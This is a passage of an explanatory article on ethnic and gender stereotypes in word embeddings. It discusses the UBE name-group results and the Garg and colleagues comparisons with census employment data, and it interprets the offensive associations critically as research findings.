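| Marquisha, Latisha, Tyrique | sweet potatoes, macaroni, green beans | – | leading rebounder, played sparingly, incoming freshman | front porch, carport, duplex | – |
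| Janice, Jeanette, Mattie | cookbook, baking, baked goods | registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman | athletic director, winningest coach, officiating | log cabin, library, fairgrounds | – |
| Amanda, Renee, Zoe | – | hostess, cheerleader, dietitian | volleyball, gymnast, setter | – | – |
| Keith, Gabe, Stan | beef, beer, hams | pitchman, retired, pundit | – | – | – |

Swinger and colleagues also ran UBE on surnames in the same embedding. Sport is not among the 12 strongest categories there, perhaps because a surname gives no hint of a person's sex and many sports words do. These are some of the surname results:

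| Surnames | Food | Jobs | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lal, Haddad, Vora | sweets, saffron, mango | shopkeeper, aspirant, taxi driver | locality, slum, hostel |
| Mendez, Aguillon, Jurado | tortillas, salsa, tequila | translator, smuggler, interpreter | – |
| Yu, Tamashiro, Feng | noodles, dumplings, soy sauce | villager, vice, housewife | prefecture, guesthouse, metropolis |
| Stein, Zucker, Avakian | kosher, bagel, hummus | co-founder, venture capitalist, psychotherapist | synagogues, skyscraper, studio |
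| Gaines, Derouen, Gaskins | fried chicken, crawfish, sweet potatoes | cheerleader, bailiff, recruiter | – |
| Cantrell, Maness, Newcomb | pecans, grits, watermelon | jailer, rancher, appraiser | fairgrounds, acre tract, concession stand |
| Romano, Klimas, Arnone | mozzarella, pasta, deli | restaurateur, plumber, firefighter | pizzeria, borough, firehouse |
| Burgess, Willson, Hatton | cider, lager, malt | schoolboy, barrister, chap | disused, derelict, leisure |

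Google released the vectors but not the news articles they were trained on, so nobody can check directly why a word is on these lists or do the kind of tracing that Brunet and colleagues did on the *New York Times*. The explanations below are interpretation unless a named source tested them.

### Currencies and the country of the text

Only four groups of first names have significant words in the money category, and in all four those words include a foreign currency. ("Lakh" is the Indian word for a hundred thousand, not a currency.) No group has "dollars", presumably because the word appears near names from every group and so doesn't distinguish between them.

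The most likely explanation, both for Rohan and rupees and for the other groups, is that news stories from a country tend to contain both its common names and its currency. An Israeli newspaper, for example, writes about people called Yael and gives prices in shekels. UBE makes this pattern more visible because it uses only lower-case words, so "India", "Mexico" and "Israel" cannot appear on its lists. Few of the remaining words are as specific to one country as the name of its currency.

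If the country of the text is the cause, it should affect every other topic too. The group with Kamal and Rohan is the only group of first names with words in all 12 categories. The only such surname group is the one with Lal and Vora, while the group with Moser and Wagner has words in four. A general prejudice against South Asians might also affect many topics, but it would be unlikely to produce "load shedding" (planned power cuts), "microfinance" or "chargesheet", which are near Lal and Vora and are ordinary words in Indian and Pakistani newspapers.

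Within the United States, the local property tax terms "mill levy", "assessed valuation" and "tax abatement" similarly lie near Boyer and Stoudt, and "millage" lies near Cantrell. Small-town papers print these terms when they cover school boards and county budgets, so the associations probably reflect the kind of newspaper the names appear in rather than anything about people with these names.

Place names provide the best independent evidence. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used 39,585 places around the world to fit a formula that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the vector of its name. With the Google News embedding, the formula explained about 55% of the variation in latitude and 57% in longitude among places held back for testing. Nearly all of that came from differences between countries. Within a country, the correlation between predicted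 and true latitude was only 0.08.

Barenholtz then looked in GloVe for the words that could carry this information. Names of places farther east lie closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and those of places farther west lie closer to "ucla" and "purdue". These words reflect which newspapers and websites mention a place, though none of them is a place name. The words near a person's name should likewise reflect where that name appears. Barenholtz writes that places in one country share "a language, a currency, institutions". *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) similarly reports that cities in the same country have similar vectors. It also reports that contextual models did not do significantly better than word2vec on geography overall.

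To test whether currencies and other economic words carry much of the information about location, Barenholtz removed the directions spanned by 27 economic terms from every place's vector and fitted the formula again. Accuracy for latitude fell by 0.008, the same as when the directions came from random words. For country names it fell by 0.095, against 0.032 for random words, but most of the accuracy remained. Information about the country is apparently spread over much of the vocabulary, and currencies are the part of it that UBE's money category can display. Barenholtz did not test names of people, so extending the result from place names like Mumbai to personal names like Rohan is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

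How strongly currencies show up also depends on the type of text an embedding is trained on. Researchers often test embeddings with puzzles such as "Japan is to yen as India is to what?" According to *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), an embedding trained on Wikipedia has low accuracy on currency puzzles because a typical currency and its country occur together only 19 times. *Word and Phrase Translation with word2vec* (2017) found that embeddings did poorly on currencies in every language it covered. It suggests that Google News did better because it contains more about the economy, a guess that fits the Wikipedia result. An embedding trained on an encyclopedia might keep the groups of names but lose much of their link to rupees.

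The peso list is less purely foreign than the others. Remittances are money that migrants send home, so the word appears partly in stories about people living in the United States. "Gross receipts" may come from New Mexico, which has a gross receipts tax instead of a sales tax. If so, the list mixes Mexican news, reporting on immigration and the local politics of one heavily Hispanic state.

### Cricket and American football

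A leg spinner is a type of slow bowler in cricket, and "dayers" looks like the second half of "one-dayers", matches that last a day. The explanation for the rupees is enough to explain why these words are near Kamal and Rohan too. Cricket is the main sport in South Asian newspapers and gets little space in American ones.

The football words are different, because the teams, the players and most of the reporters are American. The share of Black players in each position is a plausible cause of these associations. Andscape's *The NFL's racial divide* gives figures from the Institute for Diversity and Ethics in Sport for the National Football League (NFL). Almost 70% of the league's players were Black. In 2014, 99.4% of cornerbacks were Black and 12.5% of running backs, a position that includes tailbacks, were white. In 2003, 14% of wide receivers were white. All three of UBE's football words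 therefore name positions played mostly by Black players. By contrast, 19% of quarterbacks were Black, and 97.8% of kickers and punters were white. Neither "quarterback" nor "kicker" is on UBE's list for Dashaun, but their absence means little because UBE lists only three words per group.

Almost all cornerbacks in the league are Black, but they are a tiny fraction of Black men. PMI is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish the share of cornerbacks who are Black from the share of Black men who are cornerbacks. Newspapers write about a few hundred players every week, and this coverage can bring "cornerback" close to their names even though the other people with those names have never played.

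College sport probably adds to this. "Incoming freshmen", "recruiting" and "recruits" are also near the Dashaun group, in the categories for education and for groups of people. Local papers report at length on which high-school players have signed with which college, and this may be the only news coverage many young men with these names get. "Leading rebounder" and "played sparingly", which are near Marquisha and Latisha, look like phrases from reports on women's basketball.

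Stereotypes helped shape the base rate itself. The Football Players Health Study's *Examining Race Trends in the NFL* (2023) summarises data on more than 20,000 players from 1960 to 2020. Defensive backs (which include cornerbacks), running backs and wide receivers went from mostly white to mostly Black, while quarterbacks stayed mostly white. The full paper, *The Paradox of Integration* (Marquez-Velarde, Grashow and Glass, 2023), connects this to "racial stacking", in which coaches steer players into positions according to beliefs about race. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that Black quarterbacks were more likely than white ones to change position between high school and college, and that white running backs were more likely to do so than Black ones.

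Andscape reported in 2017 that no white player had started at cornerback since Jason Sehorn retired after the 2003 season. The New York Giants drafted Sehorn in 1994 and planned to play him at safety, another defensive position. "They just looked at me and thought, 'safety,'" Sehorn recalled. So "cornerback" reflects both a fact and a stereotype that helped to bring that fact about.

### Food

Most of the food words name what people in a place really cook, such as saffron, tortillas and dumplings. Another example is "maple syrup", which is near the French Canadian names Gauthier and Lafrance. "Halal" and "kosher" refer to religious rules about food, so they indicate religion more than cuisine. In Microsoft's blog post, one of UBE's designers calls "kosher", "hummus" and "bagel" stereotypical Israeli food words. But bagels are at least as typical of Jewish New York as of Israel, and the same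 three words are near the surnames Stein and Zucker. The list probably reflects American Jewish life as well as news from Israel.

For other groups, the food words are related to gender more than ethnicity. "Cookbook" and "baking" are near Janice and Jeanette, and "beef", "beer" and "hams" are near Keith and Stan. The two groups are almost equally white, but the first is nearly all female and the second nearly all male.

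"Fried chicken" is the hardest association to explain. American caricature has long used fried chicken and watermelon to mock Black people. UBE finds "fried chicken" near Dashaun and Jamell, and also near Gaines and Gaskins, whose surname group is 34% Black. But caricature does not seem to be the whole explanation, because "watermelon" is near Cantrell and Maness, in a group that is 8% Black, together with "pecans" and "grits".

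All these foods are Southern. Crawfish is a speciality of Louisiana, Derouen is a Louisiana surname, and other words near that group, such as "barrier islands" and "grouper", suggest the Southern coast. Black Americans also live disproportionately in the South. Region therefore explains the lists better than caricature alone, though caricature may also contribute. UBE assigns each word to only one group, so "watermelon" may be almost as close to Gaines as to Cantrell.

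### Jobs

The apparent occupation category contains words for kinds of people, including "villager", "schoolboy", "chap" and "retired", which are not jobs. A more serious problem is that a name's nearness to a job word does not show how the person was connected to the job.

An occupation can lie near a name because people with that name hold the job or because they are mentioned alongside someone who does. "Translator" and "interpreter" lie near Miguel and Yareli. This may be because many Hispanic people work as translators, or because reporters name people who spoke through one, as American sports pages often do with baseball players from Latin America. Similarly, a man's name can appear near "cab driver" because he drives a cab, robbed a cab driver or rode as a passenger, and near "jailer" because he is one or is held by one. Counts of how often words appear together don't distinguish between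 these cases.

For South Asian names, local reporting habits seem to matter. "Shopkeeper" is near both Kamal and Lal, and "taxi driver" is near Lal, as is "aspirant", which Indian papers use for someone seeking a place in an election or an examination. Newspapers need short descriptions of the ordinary people they quote, and Indian papers use "a shopkeeper" or "a villager" where an Ohio paper might use "a resident". An American reader sees a list of low-status jobs, and both interpretations can be true.

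Other groups' words show status more clearly. The names Stein and Zucker lie near "venture capitalist" and "psychotherapist", as well as "hedgefund managers" in another category and "insider trading" in the crime category. The financial terms fit an old stereotype about Jews and money. They also fit news from New York, as "skyscraper" among the group's place words suggests. Romano and Arnone lie near "plumber" and "firefighter", and near "mobsters" in the category for groups of people.

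The jobs near a group's names can change with the training text and with the mix of men and women in the group. fastText has two Hispanic groups, and "maid" is near the female one, which includes Alejandra and Fabiola. Crowd workers rated this association among the most offensive for that embedding, so it isn't typical, but the Hispanic group in Google News includes both men and women, which could easily have hidden the same association there.

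Large language models, like static embeddings, link names with jobs. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) prompted models with a person's name and examined the occupation in the text they generated. "Teacher" and "graphic designer" were common for almost every group. But llama-3.1-70b gave "rabbi" for 24% of prompts with White names, and command-r-plus for 16%, although very few White Americans are rabbis. Some of the names may have been recognisably Jewish, which the label "White" would hide, as it does for the group that includes Yael.

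### Places

The place words seem to come from different sections of the newspaper. "Log cabin", "library" and "fairgrounds" near Janice and Jeanette suggest notices of community events. "Picnic tables", "bleachers" and "concession stand" near Kayla suggest school sport. "Apartment complex" and "nightclub" near Dashaun, and "front porch" and "duplex" near Marquisha, are the kind of detail police reporters give about where a shooting or fire took place.

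Income and housing must also play some part. People who live in apartments or duplexes are more likely to have something happen to them there, and "carport" is a word associated with modest houses. But the lists are a poor guide to where people live. For example, "log cabin" is listed near Janice, though most people with that name do not live in one.

The words "locality", "mosque" and "slum" lie near the names Kamal, Maryam and Rohan. They sound harsher here than they would in an Indian newspaper, since "locality" is the normal Indian word for a neighbourhood and "slum" is an official category in India's census. The group combines South Asian and Muslim names from several countries, which may be why "mosque" appears. The surname group with Lal and Vora also has "locality" and "slum", but with "hostel" instead of "mosque".

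A word can be neutral to readers where it was written and demeaning to readers elsewhere, even though its association in the embedding is the same for both.

### Crime and immigration

The output that lists foods such as tortillas and saffron also contains offensive associations. One list includes both "translator" and "smuggler". The group of names that includes Miguel is near "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported", the group with Dashaun is near "aggravated assault", and the group with Kamal is near "tribesmen" and "miscreants".

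Most groups with significant crime words have different ones, and some of the differences are legal rather than social. For example, "affray", an offence in English law, is near Burgess and Hatton. "Child endangerment" and "vehicular homicide" are near Kayla and Aislynn, in a group that is 95% white, and "tax evasion" is near Daniela and Marko. Reporters evidently write about crime in connection with every kind of name, but the crimes differ, and the violent street crimes are near the names that Americans recognise as Black.

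### Which words stay with a group when the names change

Because Swinger and colleagues ran UBE twice on one embedding, once with first names and once with surnames, the vectors for ordinary words were identical both times. Comparing the two runs shows how far a result depends on which groups of names were available:

| Word | Closest group of first names | Closest group of surnames |
|---|---|---|
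| rupees | Kamal, Rohan | Lal, Vora |
| tortillas | Miguel, Yareli | Mendez, Jurado |
| smuggler | Miguel, Yareli | Mendez, Jurado |
| fried chicken | Dashaun, Jamell | Gaines, Gaskins |
| villager | Kamal, Rohan | Yu, Feng |
| prefecture | Daniela, Marko | Yu, Nakamura |
| schoolboy | Dashaun, Jamell | Burgess, Hatton |
| jailer | Dashaun, Jamell | Cantrell, Newcomb |
| felonious assault | Dashaun, Jamell | Boyer, Stoudt |

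The first four words stay with roughly the same population when surnames replace first names, and the other five move. For example, both Japan and some European countries have prefectures, but no group of first names represents East Asia, so "prefecture" was matched with a European group. With surnames, it was matched with a group that includes Yu and Nakamura.

"Jailer" and "felonious assault" matter more, because they look like clear cases of racial bias in the list of first names. Among surnames, "jailer" lies near a group that is 8% Black and "felonious assault" near one that is 3% Black. Felonious assault is a charge in Ohio and Michigan, among other states, so the phrase may partly reflect Midwestern local news. But "aggravated robbery" still lies near the surname group with the largest Black share, the one that includes Gaines. The link between Black names and violent crime therefore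 persists among surnames, but it is less uniform than the three crime words near Dashaun suggest.

This comparison is not a replication. Both runs used the same embedding, so anything peculiar to Google News would affect both.

### Odd words

Some words look out of place, such as "grams" among the foods near Dashaun and "corpus" and "roulette" among the money words. UBE's significance test helps explain why they appear. It averages the scores of a group's three words and tests only that average, so individual words have no $p$-value, and a weak word can be included because the other two are strong. If "fried chicken" and "crawfish" scored 0.12 and 0.11 and "grams" only 0.01 (invented figures), the average would be 0.08, and all three words would be reported as one significant association.

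Not every odd word is noise, though. "Grams" is among the foods because recipes and nutrition labels use it, but police reports also use it for the weight of seized drugs. It may be near Dashaun for the same reason "aggravated robbery" is, which would make it a crime word in the wrong category. In the clothing category, "waistband" may be near the same group because of reports of guns tucked into waistbands. "Roulette" may be near the group with Marko because of European casinos or Russian roulette. "Corpus" can mean the capital of a fund, which explains why it is among the money words but not why it is near Yael.

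A word's different meanings share one vector, so one meaning can determine the word's category while another determines which names it is near. "Settlements" is in the money category, presumably because of legal settlements, but it is near Yael and Shai, presumably because of Israeli settlements in the West Bank, since "settlers" and "intifada" are near the same names in another category. Similarly, "hooker" is in the sports category because it is a rugby position, but the name group closest to it is mostly female, includes Mia and Savanna, and also has "stripper" among its jobs.

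### After removing gender

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues published a version of the Google News embedding with much of the gender bias removed. They calculated a "gender direction" from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removed the part of each vector that lies along this direction for words that should be neutral. Swinger and colleagues ran UBE on this version.

Most of the ethnic and religious clusters remain. A group of names that includes Kamal is still near "shopkeeper", "halal", "slum" and "rupees". A group that is 72% Hispanic is still near "translator", "tortillas" and "pesos", though "notary" has replaced "smuggler". "Kosher" and "shekels" still appear together, now with "vodka" and "rubles".

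A little algebra shows why. If $g$ is the gender direction, with length 1, and $w$ and $v$ are two words' vectors, also with length 1, then removing the gender part from both changes their dot product to

$$w'\cdot v' = w\cdot v-(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

The dot product of two words falls by the product of their gender parts, so only links between two strongly gendered words weaken much. In an invented example, if "Rohan" has a gender part of 0.10 and "rupees" has one of 0.02, their dot product falls by a negligible 0.002. If "Amanda" and "cheerleader" have gender parts of −0.30 each, theirs falls by 0.09, which can be most of what linked them. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards changes these results slightly.

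The name groups most skewed by gender lost most of their words after debiasing. In the original embedding, the nearly all-female group that includes Amanda and the nearly all-male group that includes Keith each had significant words in five of the 12 strongest categories. In the debiased embedding, the most female group, which includes Denise and Audrey, had significant words in two, and the most male group, which includes Brian and Ernie, had none.

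The debiased embedding also has a single group of Black names, where the original had a mostly female one and a mostly male one. This group includes Shaneka, Dondre and Tavon, and is 49% female and 49% Black. Its sports words are "basketball", "sprints" and "lifting weights". The football positions are gone, probably because about half the names now belong to women. "Fried chicken" is gone too, and the group has no significant food words among the strongest results. But "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault", "felonious assault" and "jailer" remain.

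Gender bias remains in the debiased embedding, where Swinger and colleagues note that names still cluster by gender. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, explain that debiasing barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words, so words that were close together stay close. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words of the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother", and had a program sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

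Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the WEAT on names, careers and families with the debiased vectors. Names like John and Paul were still closer to career words, and names like Amy and Joan to family words, with a reported $p$-value of 0. UBE's strongest results for the same embedding include no associations for Brian and Ernie. The absence of results from UBE is therefore weak evidence that a group has no associations, because a test for a specific association may still find it.

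## Do the job associations match who holds the jobs?

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) scored many occupations by their closeness to Hispanic Americans, Asian Americans and women, then compared the scores with census data. They used the same Google News embedding in which UBE later found "translator" near "Miguel" and "cab driver" near "Dashaun".

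### From surnames to scores

Garg and colleagues represented each ethnic group by 20 surnames. They started with surnames that mostly belong to the group and surnames that many of its members have, then kept those that appeared most often in historical text. The preprint of the same title (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the full lists. The Hispanic names include Alvarez, Garcia and Castro, and the White names include Anderson, Williams and Jackson. The Asian names are mainly Chinese, such as Wong and Chen, but include Kim, Khan and Singh.

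The same steps produced almost the same list of surnames for Black Americans as for White Americans, so Garg and colleagues left Black Americans out. The overlap also affects the other groups' results. Millions of Black Americans are called Williams or Jackson, so the "White" list partly represents them, but the census figures used for comparison count only White workers.

To score an occupation, Garg and colleagues average a group's 20 vectors into one and measure the straight-line distance from that average to the occupation's vector. They then compare the distances for two groups. For a set $M$ of words, the relative norm difference is

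$$\sum_{w\in M}\left(\|\vec w-\vec v_1\|_2-\|\vec w-\vec v_2\|_2\right)$$

where $\vec v_1$ and $\vec v_2$ are the two group averages and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the length of a vector. To score a single occupation, $M$ contains just that word. A positive result means that the word is closer to group 2.

Suppose "baker" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the White average is (1, 0) and the Hispanic average is (0, 1). The distance from "baker" is √0.8, or 0.89, to the White average and √0.4, or 0.63, to the Hispanic average, so "baker" is closer to the Hispanic names by 0.26. Cosines also place it closer to the Hispanic names, at 0.8 compared with 0.6 for the White names. The choice between distances and cosines hardly matters in practice. In eight comparisons in the preprint, scores based on the two measures had correlations between 0.973 and 0.999.

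### The closest occupations

To rank occupations for three groups at once, Garg and colleagues take the average distance to the other two groups and subtract the distance to the group itself. These are the ten highest-scoring occupations for each group:

| Surnames | Closest occupations, in order |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | housekeeper, mason, artist, janitor, dancer, mechanic, photographer, baker, cashier, driver |
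| Asian | professor, official, secretary, conductor, physicist, scientist, chemist, tailor, accountant, engineer |
| White | smith, blacksmith, surveyor, sheriff, weaver, administrator, mason, statistician, clergy, photographer |

"Mason" and "photographer" are on two lists because of how the score works. A word at a distance of 1.0 from both the Hispanic and the White names, and 1.2 from the Asian names, scores 0.1 for each of the two closer groups. A word can therefore rank highly for Hispanic names mainly because it is far from Asian ones.

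"Smith" is first on the White list because it is a common surname, so its vector is near those of other common surnames regardless of who works as a smith. Garg and colleagues therefore dropped it from the census comparison. They also dropped "conductor", because one vector covers both people who work on trains and people who lead orchestras. "Weaver" and "mason" are English surnames too, but Garg and colleagues do not mention excluding them.

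Garg and colleagues see the "model minority" stereotype of Asian Americans in words such as "professor", "scientist" and "physicist". They may be right, but "official" and "secretary" suggest that some of the associations come from news about China, which often mentions officials and party secretaries. Most of the 20 surnames are Chinese, so the list could partly describe people in China, just as "rupees" near Rohan describes people in India.

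These lists share no words with the six job words, such as "smuggler" and "villager", that UBE found near the main Hispanic and East Asian surname groups in the same embedding. None of the six is among the preprint's 76 occupation words, because Garg and colleagues needed jobs with census figures, and a census has no entry for jobs like smuggler. The fit between the 76 words and the statistics, however close, therefore does not show that UBE's most offensive associations match who holds the jobs.

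### How much of the variation the scores explain

For each occupation, Garg and colleagues calculated a census figure that compares the minority group with White workers:

$$\frac{p_{\text{min}}-p_{\text{white}}}{p_{\text{min}}+p_{\text{white}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{min}}$ and $p_{\text{white}}$ are the percentages of workers in that occupation who belong to the minority group and who are White. If 15% are Hispanic and 60% are White, the figure is −45/75, or −0.6. Equal percentages would give 0. For gender, the figure is the percentage of women minus the percentage of men.

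They then fitted a straight line relating the embedding scores to the census figures. The usual measure of fit, $r^2$, is the share of the variation between occupations that the line accounts for.

| Group | Year of employment data | $r^2$ | Variation unexplained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2015 | 0.499 | 50% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 2010 | 0.279 | 72% | 15% |
| Asian | 2010 | 0.065 | 93.5% | 3% |

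The last column, calculated from $r^2$, shows how much the embedding scores can reduce the typical error in guessing an occupation's census figure, compared with always guessing the average. The reduction is 15% for Hispanic workers but only 3% for Asian workers.

All three fits are statistically significant, though the Asian one only barely ($p$ = 0.041). In the preprint, the Asian fit used a slightly different census figure and had an $r^2$ of 0.069, and the 95% confidence interval for its slope ran from near zero to almost twice the estimate. So Hispanic job associations loosely follow US employment, but there is little evidence that Asian ones follow it to any useful degree.

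Foreign news could partly explain the poor Asian fit. Another likely cause is that the surnames and the census category cover different people. For example, the census counts Filipino Americans with Spanish surnames as Asian. Nursing is a common job among Filipino Americans, and news about a Filipino nurse called Garcia would move "nurse" towards the Hispanic names.

A close fit between the embedding and the census would not rule out exaggeration, because $r^2$ would stay the same if the embedding doubled every difference between occupations. Occupations with about as many women as men had scores near zero, which gives the comparison for women a fixed reference point. The comparisons for Hispanic and Asian workers lack one, because White workers outnumber them so heavily that Garg and colleagues consider the corresponding point on the line hard to interpret. For these groups, the comparison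 can show that "janitor" is more Hispanic than "surveyor" in both the embedding and the census, but not whether the embedding overstates the gap.

### Why other studies of gender get different fits

Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of $r$ = 0.90 between how strongly occupation words are associated with women and the share of women in those occupations. Squared, this is 0.81, which is still higher than Garg and colleagues' $r^2$ of 0.499. The review article *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* gives Garg and colleagues' result as $r$ = .50, but their correlation was about 0.71.

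Even so, 0.81 is well above 0.499. Caliskan and colleagues used a different score, which they call the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT):

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\mathrm{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)}{\mathrm{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(\vec w,\vec x)}$$

The numerator is the WEAT association score, with female terms as $A$ and male terms as $B$, and WEFAT adds the division. Suppose one occupation has cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 with two female terms and 0.3 and 0.2 with two male terms, while another has cosines of 0.10 and 0.08 with the female terms and 0.06 and 0.04 with the male terms. The gap between the averages is 0.20 for the first and 0.04 for the second, but after the division both score 1.55. WEFAT thus gives the same score to an occupation weakly related to all the gender words and one strongly related to them, if the pattern is the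 same. The relative norm difference would give the two very different scores.

Two more studies outside the United States found weaker correlations. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, compared the associations of 62 occupations with official British statistics and found a correlation of 0.57. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, trained an embedding for each year from 1900 to 1998 on Japanese books and magazines. For 18 occupations, they found a correlation of 0.364 with the share of women in each occupation in the Japanese census.

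With every result converted to $r^2$, the range is very wide:

| Study | Embedding | Occupations | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | GloVe, web text | 50, US | 0.81 |
| Garg and colleagues, preprint | GloVe, web text | US list | 0.127 |
| Garg and colleagues | word2vec, Google News | US list | 0.499 |
| Sutton and colleagues | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 62, UK | 0.32 |
| Garg and colleagues, preprint | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | US list | 0.085 |
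| Sakai and colleagues | Japanese books and magazines | 18, Japan | 0.13 |

The web-text embeddings in the first two rows both come from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and may be the same embedding, yet their fits are 0.81 and 0.127. The fits for the two GloVe embeddings built from Wikipedia and newswire differ by a factor of almost four. The training text cannot explain gaps like these, so the choice of score, gender words and occupations must matter a great deal. None of these studies separates the effects of those three choices. Caliskan and colleagues did not run WEFAT on ethnicity, so these results don't show whether it would also have raised the Hispanic and Asian figures.

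Ambiguous words probably make some job associations match the workforce less closely. In Sutton and colleagues' embedding, "secretary" is among the occupations most strongly associated with men, although most office secretaries are women. The embedding was trained partly on newswire, where a secretary is often a government minister.

Sutton and colleagues also removed a gender direction from their embedding, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for Google News. The correlation between the embedding's gender associations for jobs and British employment fell to 0.178 and was no longer significant. The procedure weakens accurate associations as well as stereotypes.

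### Embeddings from 1910 to 1990

Garg and colleagues also used nine embeddings from earlier work, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on text from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. They compared each embedding with the census for the same decade.

For women, the fit between an occupation's score and its share of women was significant in every decade, with an $r^2$ of at least 0.123. A single line through all the decades had an $r^2$ of 0.236, and letting the line shift from decade to decade raised it only to 0.298. Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade. The preprint's separate lines for each decade are less uniform, with slopes of about 47 for the 1910s and 22 for the 1990s, though the margins of error are wide. In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of women and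 men were closer to male words.

The comparison over time for Asian Americans is much coarser. It averages the embedding scores and the census figures over all occupations, which leaves nine pairs of numbers, and shows that the two averages rose together. If writers mentioned Asian people at work more often as the Asian American population grew, every occupation word could move towards Asian surnames and produce this result, even if the embeddings linked the names to the wrong jobs. The averages show that the embeddings reflected a growing Asian presence in American working life, but they are not evidence that the scores for "chemist" or "tailor" followed the actual number of Asian chemists or tailors.

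### Testing for stereotypes beyond the census

Garg and colleagues then asked whether the embedding contains stereotypes that employment figures cannot explain. They used data from an earlier study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which crowd workers rated how strongly people associate occupations with men or women. The preprint lists 44 occupations with both a rating and a census figure.

The test relies on residuals, the differences between actual values and the values a fitted line predicts. If two hypothetical occupations are both 40% women, a line based only on the census predicts the same embedding score for both. If one is closer to male words than predicted and the other closer to female words, the census cannot explain the difference. Repeating the procedure with the crowd ratings gives a second set of residuals, which show where people consider a job more male or more female than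 its workforce would suggest. If the embedding contains the same stereotypes that people hold, the two sets should match.

The two sets of residuals agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.811. On their own, the crowd ratings also fitted the embedding better than the census figures did, with an $r^2$ of 0.655 against 0.452. When Garg and colleagues put both into one regression in the preprint, the census figures added nothing significant. The preprint's correlation between residuals was lower, at 0.65, so the strength of the agreement depends on how one expresses the share of women.

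This is good evidence that the embedding's gender associations go beyond employment figures, but it has at least one other possible explanation. Garg and colleagues used employment figures from 2015, while the news articles were older. If an occupation had recently gained many women, the articles and the raters' impressions could both reflect the earlier, lower share of women. The shared residual would then come from an outdated base rate rather than a belief that was never accurate.

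Some individual residuals have nothing to do with stereotypes. The preprint lists "secretary" as the occupation furthest on the male side of the prediction, probably again because the word is also a title for government ministers. "Sailor" is on the female side, though people may not think of sailors as women. The line predicts a very male score for a job done almost entirely by men, so a less male score counts as a deviation towards women.

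Garg and colleagues ran the residual test for gender only. They had no ratings of how strongly people associate each job with Hispanic or Asian Americans, so **their study does not test whether ethnic job associations exceed base rates**. The large unexplained share for Asian workers, 93.5%, cannot fill the gap. It may contain stereotypes, but it also contains news from abroad, words with several meanings and plain noise, and only independent ratings could pick out the stereotypes. (Their comparison of ethnic associations with student surveys concerned personality traits, not jobs.)

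An ethnic version would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask people which groups they associate with each of the 64 occupations in the preprint's ethnic fits, then repeat the two regressions. A better version would also replace the Google News embedding with one trained only on American text. Otherwise the embedding might link Chinese surnames with a job because of news from China, while the raters link them because of beliefs about Americans.

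### Language models, and the missing tests for food, sport and places

More recent comparisons of race with labour statistics mostly concern large language models. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) studies workers that four models invented for 41 occupations. With DeepSeek, 97% of the invented workers in the median occupation belonged to a single race. The study also measured racial variety by entropy, which is zero when everyone belongs to one group and rises as the mix becomes more even. Gemini came close to real proportions, but the other three models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83, against 1.31 in the US figures. $r^2$ cannot detect this kind of exaggeration. A similar check on a static embedding would first need a way to turn distances into percentages of workers.

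*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) compared models' hiring choices among racially distinctive names with US labour figures for 30 occupations. Half of the occupations were mostly male and half mostly female, but GPT-3.5 favoured female names in 23 of them and Llama 3 in 22. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) asks models about base rates directly, for example whether Black or White workers were overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020. A model could answer correctly and still choose between names in a biased way, so the benchmark measures knowledge of base rates rather than association.

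No published test seems to compare ethnic associations in static embeddings with statistics on food consumption, sports participation or housing. The closest work on sport concerns gender. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained a separate embedding on 2018 tweets from each US state and Washington, D.C., and measured how strongly nine sets of words were associated with women rather than men in each place. Words about persistence and devotion were more associated with women where the gap between men's and women's exercise rates was smaller, with an $r^2$ of 0.41. None of the other eight sets exceeded 0.09 for exercise. None of the nine was a list of sports, so the result is little evidence of whether "volleyball" lies near the names of people who play it.

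The match between "cornerback" and the racial make-up of the NFL is not a test of this kind either, because UBE had already selected the words being compared. A fair test would score every item on a list of sports or foods fixed in advance, including those with no obvious ethnic link. It would also have to specify whose behaviour counts, since professional and recreational football have different players. Food raises a similar problem, since many people who eat tortillas are not Hispanic. Religious groups are harder still to test, because the US census does not collect data on religion, so even a comparison of jobs would need figures from another source.

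## Do the associations match what people believe about groups?

A stereotype is a widely shared belief, so the most direct way to check whether an embedding reflects one is to survey people. In the surveys so far, embeddings agree well with what Americans believe about men and women. For race, they agree well on music and sport, but on jobs they do no better than guessing in the one survey that allows a separate check. The evidence on Hispanic and Asian Americans is limited.

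### Matching words to names

To check UBE's output, Swinger and colleagues hired US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each task covered one of the 12 strongest word categories in an embedding. At least 18 workers saw the name groups, each represented by five names, and the sets of three words that UBE had picked for them. They then decided which group each set would stereotypically go with.

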